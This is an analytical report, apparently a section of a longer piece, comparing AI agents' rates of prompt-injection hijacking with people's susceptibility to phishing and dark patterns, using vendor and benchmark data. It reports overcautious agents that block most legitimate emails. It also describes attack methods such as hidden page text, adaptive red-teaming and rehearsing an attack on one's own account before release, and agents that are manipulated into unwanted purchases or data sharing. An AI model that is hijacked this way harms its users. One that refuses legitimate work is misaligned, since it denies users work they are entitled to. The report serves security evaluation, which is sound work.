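Safeguards have helped less outside the browser. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer, they reduced the share of successful attempts only from 7.14% to 5.11%. An attacker who kept trying still succeeded at least once in eight of 14 scenarios, compared with seven without safeguards. Anthropic attributes the increase to a scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which could easily be chance.

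*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions Anthropic's claim that safeguards make up for Opus 4.8 being less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The test results support the critique in coding and computer use, but not in browser use. With safeguards and extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting) turned on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 3.9% of browser scenarios and against Opus 4.7 in 12.4%. In coding, they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 37.5% of scenarios and against Opus 4.7 in 25%. In computer use, the rates were 57.1% for Opus 4.8 and 14.3% for Opus 4.7.

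### Browser, coding and computer use

Security engineers use the term "surface" for each kind of environment where an agent can be attacked. The table gives Anthropic's figures for three surfaces, taken from the Opus 5 system card and measured with extended thinking. The safeguards are auto mode in the browser and probes alone on the other two surfaces.

| Surface | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
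|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on every surface. Results are harder to compare between surfaces because the attackers differed. Human professionals made ten attempts per scenario in the browser, while an automated tool made 200 in coding. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.8 to mean that the same class of attack works far more often in a browser than in coding, but the different attackers could also explain the gap.

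Comparisons between models on the same surface are safer, and they show that a model's resistance on one surface is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. In computer use, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5, at 0.82% to 2.25%. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in the browser, where the rate without it was 17.8%, but less vulnerable in coding, where that rate was 17.44%.

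Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test the company reports. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), goes slightly further and calls it more resistant than Opus 5. But the system card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, so a buyer should check the result for the intended use before relying on the general claim.

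Models from the same family can also differ in how well they resist hijacking. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the budget model, is less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are from the same generation. Most of the difference appears when the model operates a graphical interface. Companies often choose small models for high-volume work, where an agent may read a lot of text from strangers.

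### Where the attacks come from

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks. Developers can train a model to resist everything on the list, but attackers can then write new attacks. An adaptive attacker is therefore a better stand-in for a determined criminal.

Opus 4.8's near-zero hijacking rates on older tests reflected weak attacks as much as the model's resistance. Attacks almost never succeeded against it on Anthropic's earlier automated browser test. Anthropic then had professional red-teamers look for new attacks in more complex web environments, and those attacks broke the same model in 62.8% of scenarios. In coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, at first found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. After Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger version, it broke Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios.

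The attacks keep improving, so figures from different system cards often do not form a trend. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 0.3% of single coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. Six months later the corresponding figure for Opus 4.8 was 7.03%, more than 20 times as high. Anthropic warns against comparing the two because it used a stronger attacker the second time. The only reliable comparisons are between models that faced the same attacks, such as those in the table.

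Even then, the comparison may not be fair to every model. Many tests that developers describe as adaptive adapt the attack to one model and then replay it against others. Red-teamers developed the attacks behind Opus 4.8's 31.5% rate against Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat describes the attacker as one "that adapted in real time". Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 40.0%, and some of the apparent improvement may exist only because nobody had fitted the attacks to Opus 4.8.

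A live contest avoids this problem. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Gray Swan ran a one-week competition in which experts attacked several models directly, without knowing which model they faced. The competition covered only 12 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

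Success rates also depend on how the test attacks were selected. Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection (injection through content the agent reads) builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Contestants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios, trying to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. The benchmark's makers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. An average attack from the competition would presumably succeed less often.

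Staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards helped write the competition paper. This makes the test less likely to favour one company, although the companies helped create a test of their own models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a clear disadvantage on the benchmark because contestants attacked it directly in the competition that supplied the attacks. Anthropic therefore does not treat its score as comparable.

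On this benchmark, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had concluded that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. That was a fair summary in November 2025, but it is too pessimistic for the best models of 2026.

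### Figures for OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic publishes more about prompt injection than its competitors do, which can make its products look worse. In the spring of 2026, a reader could find a 31.5% hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 but no comparable number for any rival model.

OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5's resistance to known attacks through connectors, the links that let a chatbot use services such as email. The model, released in April, scored 0.963, while the earlier GPT-5.4, in its thinking mode, had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18-fold.

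The 3.7% can't be meaningfully compared with the identical rate for Opus 5 in the browser without safeguards, because the tests used different attacks on different surfaces. OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic used strong attacks from professional red-teamers.

The Gray Swan benchmark allows a more direct comparison, since Anthropic ran it on other companies' models. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that generation, a single attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The cheaper variants, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% after 15 attempts. Meta's Muse Spark had the best 15-attempt result outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, but the test may have favoured its competitors. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others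 through their public services, which may have included some.

According to the July 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red that outperformed human red-teamers. Training GPT-5.6 against it substantially reduced the success of injections. Yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5, whose rate was 20.8%. GPT-Red's attacks may differ from those that human contestants invented, and resistance to one kind may have carried over poorly to the other. Buyers therefore have good reason to ask whether a vendor tested its model on attacks from the same source that it trained on.

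VentureBeat found that Google's documents for Gemini 3 described better resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in September 2026, is 217 pages long. In his post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to injection "world class" but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

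Meta reported that its safeguard software, LlamaFirewall, reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. This result is useful to someone who plans to install LlamaFirewall, but it gives little information about how well a Meta model would resist the same attacks alone.

### Tests that the developers do not run

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks, one of which covers prompt injection. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch report, gives the lowest rate as 2.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes these rates as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks,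 so the rate for a single attack is probably much lower.

Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Open models generally did worse on the tracker than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that runs an open model itself also has to supply the safeguards that a vendor would otherwise provide.

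Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its independence is limited, though, because it developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia and supplies attack tools to Anthropic. Nvidia's model had the worst injection score, so the partnership does not seem to have skewed the results in Nvidia's favour.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, is more independent of the developers and generally finds higher rates. It takes office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks modelled on real ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases.

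The table shows PromptArmor's results beside rates from Gray Swan's tests. The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's system card and the others from the tracker, so the attacks may not be identical.

| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attacks | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
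| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

The same models do well or badly on both tests, but Opus 5's rate is five times as high on FrontierBreach. PromptArmor's tasks are long and its attacks are new to the developers, and either could explain the difference. The leaderboard is also labeled "k=5", which probably means five attempts at each case. If a model fails a case when even one of the five attempts succeeds, the rate for one attempt would be lower than 10.0%.

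GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, had a rate of 7.6% on FrontierBreach, less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That difference is far larger than the margins of error. But the gap between Astra and Opus 5 is too small for the test to show which is safer, because PromptArmor gives margins of about four percentage points either way for both.

PromptArmor sells protection, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It advertises FrontierBreach's high success rates against leading models as a strength, and calls it the only known benchmark to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker also records successful attacks on that model. PromptArmor's incentives are a reason to treat FrontierBreach as a test of what strong attacks can do, but its results are no less relevant to a company whose agents will handle the same kind of work.

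### What zero out of 129 shows

Anthropic recorded no successful hijacks of Opus 5 with auto mode, the strongest result in any of these tests. But the test used a limited number of scenarios, and a model with a real weakness could avoid being hijacked in all of them by luck.

Suppose that attackers could break a fixed share *p* of scenarios like those in the test, and that the 129 scenarios were independent draws. The chance of seeing no successes would then be (1 − *p*)^129. If *p* were 5%, this chance would be about 0.1%, so the result practically rules out a rate that high. If *p* were 1%, the chance would be 27%, so seeing no successes would not be surprising.

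Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would give a 5% chance of no hijackings in 129 trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%. The result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate from zero to about 2.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick approximation, and 3/129 is also about 2.3%.

The 2.3% limit is a share of scenarios, each with ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but that would be valid only if the ten attempts at a scenario were independent. The results without safeguards suggest they are not, because the 48 or so successes against Opus 5 all fell in 11 scenarios. Anthropic also found no successes when it ran Opus 5 without extended thinking, but it used the same scenarios, so that result does not double the sample.

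With auto mode on, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in one of 129 scenarios and Opus 5 in none, a difference that could easily be chance. Opus 5 is clearly better without safeguards, but this test can't establish that it is also better with auto mode on. The uncertainty is much greater in smaller tests. In the computer-use test, attackers broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about a third.

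Chance matters less than the assumption that the scenarios are independent draws from the attacks an agent will face. Anthropic selected the scenarios, and it probably reused attacks from its earlier test, since it reports exactly the same rates for Opus 4.8 without safeguards in both system cards. If so, the red-teamers devised these attacks against Opus 4.7, before anyone could try them on Opus 5. Someone who attacked Opus 5 and auto mode directly might well succeed, as the red-teamers did with Opus 4.8 after its near-zero rate on the previous test, so the 2.3% is not an upper limit on such an attacker's success rate.

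### Strong attacks and ordinary use

The test rates overstate how often agents are hijacked in ordinary browsing. An agent can only be hijacked if it encounters an injection, and most web pages presumably contain none. Anthropic chose its 129 environments so that the agent always saw the attack, so the published rate is the chance of a hijacking once an attack has reached the agent. The chance for an ordinary task is that rate multiplied by the exposure rate, which is how often an agent in ordinary use encounters content with a workable injection.

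Suppose, for illustration, that one browsing task in 10,000 involved an injection as strong as those in Anthropic's test. At Opus 5's hijacking rate of 3.70% without safeguards, about one task in 270,000 would end in a hijacking. If one task in 100 involved such an injection, about one in 2,700 would. The test's hijacking rate is the same in both cases, so a user can't work out from it which case is closer to the truth.

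The test attacks are also likely to be stronger than most real ones, because Gray Swan's benchmark keeps only attacks that worked well on several models. Similarly, if the medical centre in San Diego had sent its staff only the email about vacation policy, its click rate would have been more than twice as high and would have overstated how often staff click on the average phishing email.

Anthropic calls the conditions in its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and can try many times. The company argues that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

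This argument is convincing for an agent that a company has built for its own staff, with instructions and tools that outsiders never see. It is weaker for a consumer product. Anyone can subscribe to a browser agent and test an attack on their own account, perhaps hundreds of times, until it works. They can then release it to targets that may see it only once. Anthropic itself points out that a single injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

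## Testing people and agents on the same deceptions

Human click rates and agent hijacking rates come from tests that use different lures and count different things as failures. A fairer test would give people and agents the same task with the same deception and count how often each is fooled. Researchers have run such tests, mostly with dark patterns, which are interface features designed to steer users into choices they did not intend, such as an express shipping box that an online shop has ticked in advance.

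Website owners build dark patterns to influence human customers, so unlike prompt injections, they contain no command meant for an AI system. An injection typically makes an agent do something unrelated to its task, such as forwarding an email, while a dark pattern makes it do the task in a way that harms the user's finances or privacy. How often agents fall for dark patterns therefore doesn't measure how often they would be hijacked. Dark patterns are still useful for research because a person and an agent can be tested on the same page while trying to buy the same thing.

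### Two studies that disagree

For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks on artificial websites and took another 100 from archived copies of real ones. Each task has a clear goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and each page contains a dark pattern that a careful user can avoid. They recruited 200 people online, gave them the same instructions and pages as the agents, and did not mention dark patterns. The patterns worked on people in 31.0% of attempts on the artificial sites and 33.4% on the archived ones.

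The dark patterns worked much more often on the agents, in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts on the artificial sites, depending on the agent, and in 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's abstract puts the agents' rate at over 70% for both kinds of site, but on the real ones only the agent running GPT-4o exceeded 70%. The patterns were clearly the cause, because when the researchers removed them from the artificial sites, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks and none ended up with the unwanted result.

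Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found no such gap in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to add dark patterns to the live pages of 55 websites, including Starbucks and UPS, and wrote 313 tasks that led users to these patterns. The 29 human participants thought they were in a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 believed the patterns came from the websites. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

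Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between people and agents overall, but this doesn't prove that the two groups are equally susceptible. With about 300 results for people and slightly fewer for each agent, they could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points, though not one of forty.

The table shows how often the patterns worked on people and on the models that appear in both studies. The figures from Cuvin and colleagues are for the artificial sites, except those in the last two rows, which come from a smaller test of 60 tasks.

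| | Cuvin and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in other developers' agent software | 68.3% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's computer-use tool | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 41.7% | 36.3% |

### Why the results differ

The human rates are almost identical, even though Guo and colleagues' participants were mostly young, well-educated people who shopped online every week. The studies therefore differ in their agent results, and the choice of models can't explain the difference, because the same models did well in one study and badly in the other.

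Part of the difference between the studies might come from the software that turns a web page into something the model can read and carries out the model's clicks. Among the well-known models that Cuvin and colleagues tested, dark patterns worked least often on the agents that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tools, and these rates were the closest to the other study's. But those two agents also failed in 27.6% and 38.3% of runs. If these were runs in which the agent neither reached the goal nor triggered the dark pattern, the patterns worked in about two-thirds of the remaining runs, almost as often as on the other agents. Guo and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never responded to the pattern, so failures of this kind did not lower their rates.

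A comparison by type of dark pattern is more informative. The two studies agree closely on tricks that rely on the user not noticing something. Cuvin and colleagues' "sneaking" category covers hidden fees, items added to the basket and pre-ticked options. These patterns worked on people 54.5% of the time and on GPT-5 62.5% of the time. For pre-ticked options, Guo and colleagues' figures were 55.9% and 63.3%.

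The two studies' results differ most for social proof, meaning messages about how many other customers have bought or liked something. These messages worked on GPT-5 in 88.6% of attempts in the first study and 6.7% in the second. For people, the rates were 17.7% and 9.1%.

The most likely reason is that the tasks differed in how much they left the agent to decide. Guo and colleagues made their instructions specific enough that an agent would not need to ask follow-up questions. Their example of social proof promotes a free trial that nobody requested, with a "No, thanks" button beside it. An agent that knows what it has to buy can decline the trial. Some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks were vaguer. One told the agent to buy "the best Air Fryer", and a pop-up urged visitors to secure Air Fryer B before it sold out.

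When Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to reason, it dismissed this pop-up's message as "classic marketing" and later chose a different air fryer. With far more room, it closed the pop-up but later took the message as a hint that the product might be worth buying. If the user hasn't said what makes an air fryer good, popularity is some evidence of quality, and an agent that relies on it is being gullible rather than disobedient. People who have seen hundreds of such messages tend to ignore them.

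Neither study tested this explanation, and it can't account for everything. Agents also did far worse than people against what Cuvin and colleagues call obstruction, where the site makes the user's preferred option hard to reach. It worked on GPT-5 95.9% of the time and on people 44.0% of the time. Guo and colleagues had no such category. Still, judging from the two studies together, giving a shopping agent a precise instruction probably removes much of its disadvantage.

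### Agents that avoid a trick by failing the task

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models, and the success rate of dark patterns rose from roughly 40% for the smallest to 73.7% for the largest. But the smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest, so some of the difference may arise because it failed before it could be manipulated, for example before reaching a checkout where it could buy an unwanted warranty.

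In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, all running GPT-4o, on four purpose-built websites with one dark pattern active at a time. The patterns worked 41% of the time on average, but the rate was 12.1% for Agent-E and 72.3% for Skyvern. The agents with the lowest rates were also the worst at their tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents failed the task and avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or given up before the pattern could take effect.

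The difference remains among completed tasks. According to the published breakdown, Agent-E fell for the pattern in about 28% of the tasks it completed, and another agent, BrowserUse, in about 77%. Agent-E may have completed mainly the easier tasks, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was more careful. The study had no human participants, so the 41% average can't show whether agents are more or less gullible than people.

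The rest of the evidence on capability is mixed. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the success rate of dark patterns rose from 57.7% to 71.2%, while the share of tasks the model completed fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. Greater competence can't explain that result, and the air fryer example suggests that the model's own reasoning sometimes led it into the trap. But changing the amount of reasoning hardly affected OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o. The claim that capability itself makes agents gullible is well supported only for the step from very weak models to moderately good ones.

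All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Resistance to prompt injection can improve quickly, as it did between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but resistance to dark patterns may not improve as quickly. A model can learn to ignore commands on a web page, but it can't ignore everything a shop says about its products, because it needs that information to shop.

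### Agents facing ordinary phishing

Phishing emails are closer to the vendors' comparison, since criminals send them to people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports a test in which 11 models each judged 2,000 AI-written emails, half of them phishing emails with links from real attacks. The models decided whether an agent should follow or block the link in each email under ten different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent.

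The share of phishing emails that agents let through depended heavily on their instructions. Averaged over the models, it was 7% when the prompt told them to put security first and 55% when it told them to be efficient. For GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, the rate ranged from under 1% to 97%. The paper attributes its most extreme failure rates to "adversarially optimized" prompts in one passage, but elsewhere it calls the efficiency prompt a natural default. The second description seems more accurate, since that prompt only tells the agent that it is an executive assistant whose main concern is avoiding delays. A company could easily write something similar without thinking about security.

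Caution also led agents to block legitimate emails, 57% of them on average under the security-first prompt. Across the six prompts that ranged from cautious to permissive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 let through only about 3% of phishing emails but blocked 70% of legitimate ones, which would make it useless as an assistant. Gemini 3 Flash blocked 11% of legitimate emails and let through 38% of phishing emails.

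A more precise instruction reduced both kinds of error, at least on this set of emails. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link, it caught 93.7% of the phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the legitimate emails. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the sender and the link. With the same prompt, the model caught only 30.1% of such emails. It also blocked 72% of a separate set of genuine emails that linked to another domain, as video meeting invitations often do.

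No people judged these emails, and the human rates that the paper cites come from other studies. Those studies count clicks and don't measure how often employees wrongly ignore genuine emails. The models also had an advantage, because being asked for a verdict on every email hinted that some were dangerous, whereas an employee in a phishing simulation is busy with other work. But the links were deliberately hard to recognise, and many were on trusted services such as Google Docs. It isn't clear whether people would have done better or worse on the same emails.

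### Suspicion and the urge to stop

Security writer Bruce Schneier, who described the CometJacking attack, and computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that people have protections that language models lack. People judge a request against several layers of context, such as who is asking and what is appropriate in the situation. They also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop when something seems wrong. An accounts clerk who receives an odd payment request may call the supplier before paying. Schneier and Raghavan concede that people fall for scams too, so their argument is about what people usually do.

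Only something odd triggers the interruption reflex, and good deceptions contain nothing odd. Several of Guo and colleagues' participants said that they barely read pop-ups and closed them automatically. This habit helped against pop-up advertisements, 86% of which they avoided, and against buttons worded to make them feel guilty. It did not help with confusing wording, which deceived them slightly more than half the time, or with fees hidden behind a link that 82% of participants never opened. Context can also help the attacker, as it probably did in the San Diego hospital's email about vacation policy.

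Agents sometimes stop to ask the user, as OpenAI's retrained Atlas agent does. In Guo and colleagues' test, OpenAI's computer-use model asked for confirmation so often that the researchers had a second language model answer for the user, and it approved every request for permission. The agent's 36.3% rate was therefore measured with a stand-in user who approved everything, and a real user might have refused some of the purchases.

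Language models also show some suspicion. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 81% of the legitimate emails, and a safety prompt made GPT-5.4 far harder to trick in He and colleagues' simulation. Operators can make an agent as suspicious as they like, but making it suspicious of the right things is difficult because it requires the context that Schneier and Raghavan emphasise. An employee usually knows whether the company uses the supplier named in an email, while an agent that sees one email at a time may have no way to find out.

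They are also right that noticing a problem doesn't always lead to stopping. Cuvin and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of an agent that noticed express shipping was already selected, remarked that it was rather expensive, and carried on to the checkout. Another agent recognized that a double negative in a privacy question was deceptive, worked out what it meant, and then gave the answer that shared its user's data.

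The researchers also told four agents which kind of dark pattern was on the page and how to avoid it. This warning reduced the patterns' average success rate from about 75% to 46%, still higher than the 31.0% for people who had received no warning. In Lain and colleagues' phishing experiment, a one-line warning reduced human clicks by about two-thirds. These agents were evidently worse than people at acting on a warning, though the experiments used different deceptions and newer models may have improved.

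### Content that only a machine reads

Some attacks on agents have no human counterpart because a person would never see them. The code behind a web page can contain text that the browser doesn't display, or displays in white on white or in letters too small to notice. An agent that reads the code still receives this text. Cuvin and colleagues list injections in hidden parts of a page among the attacks that earlier researchers had designed only for agents.

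An agent that reads only screenshots won't see text the browser never displays, but it can still pick up text too faint for a person to notice. CometJacking has no human counterpart either.

Such attacks never work on people, however careless, so phishing data cannot help estimate how often they work on agents. Comparing agents with people also does not help identify the remedy, which is to control what text reaches the model.

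Even an ordinary page can look different to a person and an agent. In Guo and colleagues' study, some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see. Browser Use, a program that reads the page's code as well as a screenshot, draws a box around each button, so agents running it avoided between 93% and 100% of pop-up advertisements. The two agents that received only screenshots avoided 65.5%. The screenshot agents avoided 83.9% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, while Browser Use with Gemini or Claude avoided less than half, because its boxes sometimes left out the small label that identified the button as an advertisement.

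Agents can also act in ways that people can't. Ersoy and colleagues describe a BrowserUse agent that could press buttons behind an open pop-up. While trying to get past several pop-ups to a news article, it pressed the "donate now" button in a political advertisement. It had ignored that button when the advertisement was the only dark pattern on the site. The agent seems to have been confused about the state of the page rather than persuaded to donate. A human baseline for this scenario wouldn't measure the same thing, because a person would have to close the pop-ups before pressing the button.

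### A protocol for a fair comparison

The studies so far suggest how to design a more conclusive test. An employer that already sends its staff simulated phishing emails is well placed to run one. It could give an agent a copy of each participating employee's inbox, including the same simulated email, and connect the agent to imitation accounts so that it can't do real damage. The employee and the agent would have the same task, such as dealing with the morning's messages, and the same background information. The employer would need employees' consent to copy their inboxes, but it could ask for this well in advance and for a broader study of office work.

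Testers should warn neither employees nor agents. Phishing simulations normally give employees no warning and explain the test afterwards. For agents, testers should use the product's ordinary instructions and not ask for a verdict on each email, as *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* did. If the company's filters or warning banners protect its employees, the agent should have its usual safeguards too, or the testers should switch off both.

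Testers should count the same harms for people and agents, such as a password entered on a fake page, a confidential file sent or a payment made. They shouldn't count clicks, because agents routinely open links to read them. If the agent asks for permission, the inbox's owner should answer, and the attack should count as successful only if the harmful action goes ahead. Using a script to answer would make the agent look more vulnerable than it is if the script always approved, or less vulnerable if it always refused.

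The results should include how much ordinary work the people and the agents each completed and how many genuine requests they refused. Without these figures, an agent that gets stuck would seem as safe as one that recognises the attack, and an agent that blocks most of its user's email would seem safer than either.

Because the rates are likely to be low, a comparison needs many employees and agent runs. Suppose that 8% of employees would fall for a given lure, about the rate Lain and colleagues found without warnings, and that the agent's true rate were 4%. The testers would need about 550 employees and 550 independent agent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A study with 29 participants could detect only much larger gaps unless each person faced many lures, and people might become suspicious after the first few.

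Finally, the testers should report three kinds of material separately. The first is ordinary phishing written for people. The second is text that both people and agents can see but that addresses an AI system, like the "compliance validation" email that OpenAI described. Most people would presumably ignore it, but nobody has a figure until it is tested. The third is content that only a machine reads, for which the human rate is zero by design. In a combined average, the gap between people and agents would depend largely on how many hidden injections the testers included.

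## Retries, scale and shared weaknesses

A fair test would give each employee and each agent one chance to fail. Real attackers can try again, and can practise in private before they send anything to a victim. Text that works on one agent may also work on thousands of others that run the same model. So even if employees and agents both failed 1% of the time in the test, the risks could be very different.

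### At least one success in *n* attempts

Suppose that every attempt on a target succeeds with probability *p*, and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^n. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, which gives:

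chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. Lowering the chance per attempt to 0.1% means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, but someone who can retry freely will still get through eventually.

Agents usually resist repeated attempts better than this formula predicts. In Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder reported a rate of 33.6% after ten attempts, which is close to the prediction, but only 63% after 100.

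The formula goes wrong because it applies one average rate to scenarios that vary in difficulty. If 37% of the scenarios resisted every attack and each attempt at the other 63% succeeded 7.5% of the time, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 4.7%. Attackers would then break 34% of the scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly the reported figures. Other mixtures would also fit, including some in which attacks on the hardest scenarios succeed once in many thousands of attempts. But some scenarios must be much more resistant than the average. If every scenario had the same 4.7% rate, fewer than one in 100 would survive 100 attempts, but more than a third did.

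People differ in the same way. At the medical centre in San Diego, the average click rate was 12.7% per email. If every employee had been equally likely to click, about 66% would have clicked at least once over eight emails. The actual figure was 56%, because some people clicked repeatedly and others never did.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar pattern with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes its tests on five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when the researchers tried each attack 25 times. If the attempts had been independent, three would have been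 enough to reach 92%.

The table compares the reported rates after repeated attempts with those the formula gives. The Opus 4.5 coding figures and all the Opus 5 figures are for the models with extended thinking and no safeguards.

| Target | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical centre staff, phishing emails | 12.7% | Up to 8 | 56% | 66% |
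| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

In every row, the reported rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent. The difference is greatest for Opus 5, where all the successful attempts came from one scenario. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, Opus 5's rate rose from 0.2% after one attempt to 2.0% after 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). If the attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would be about 3%.

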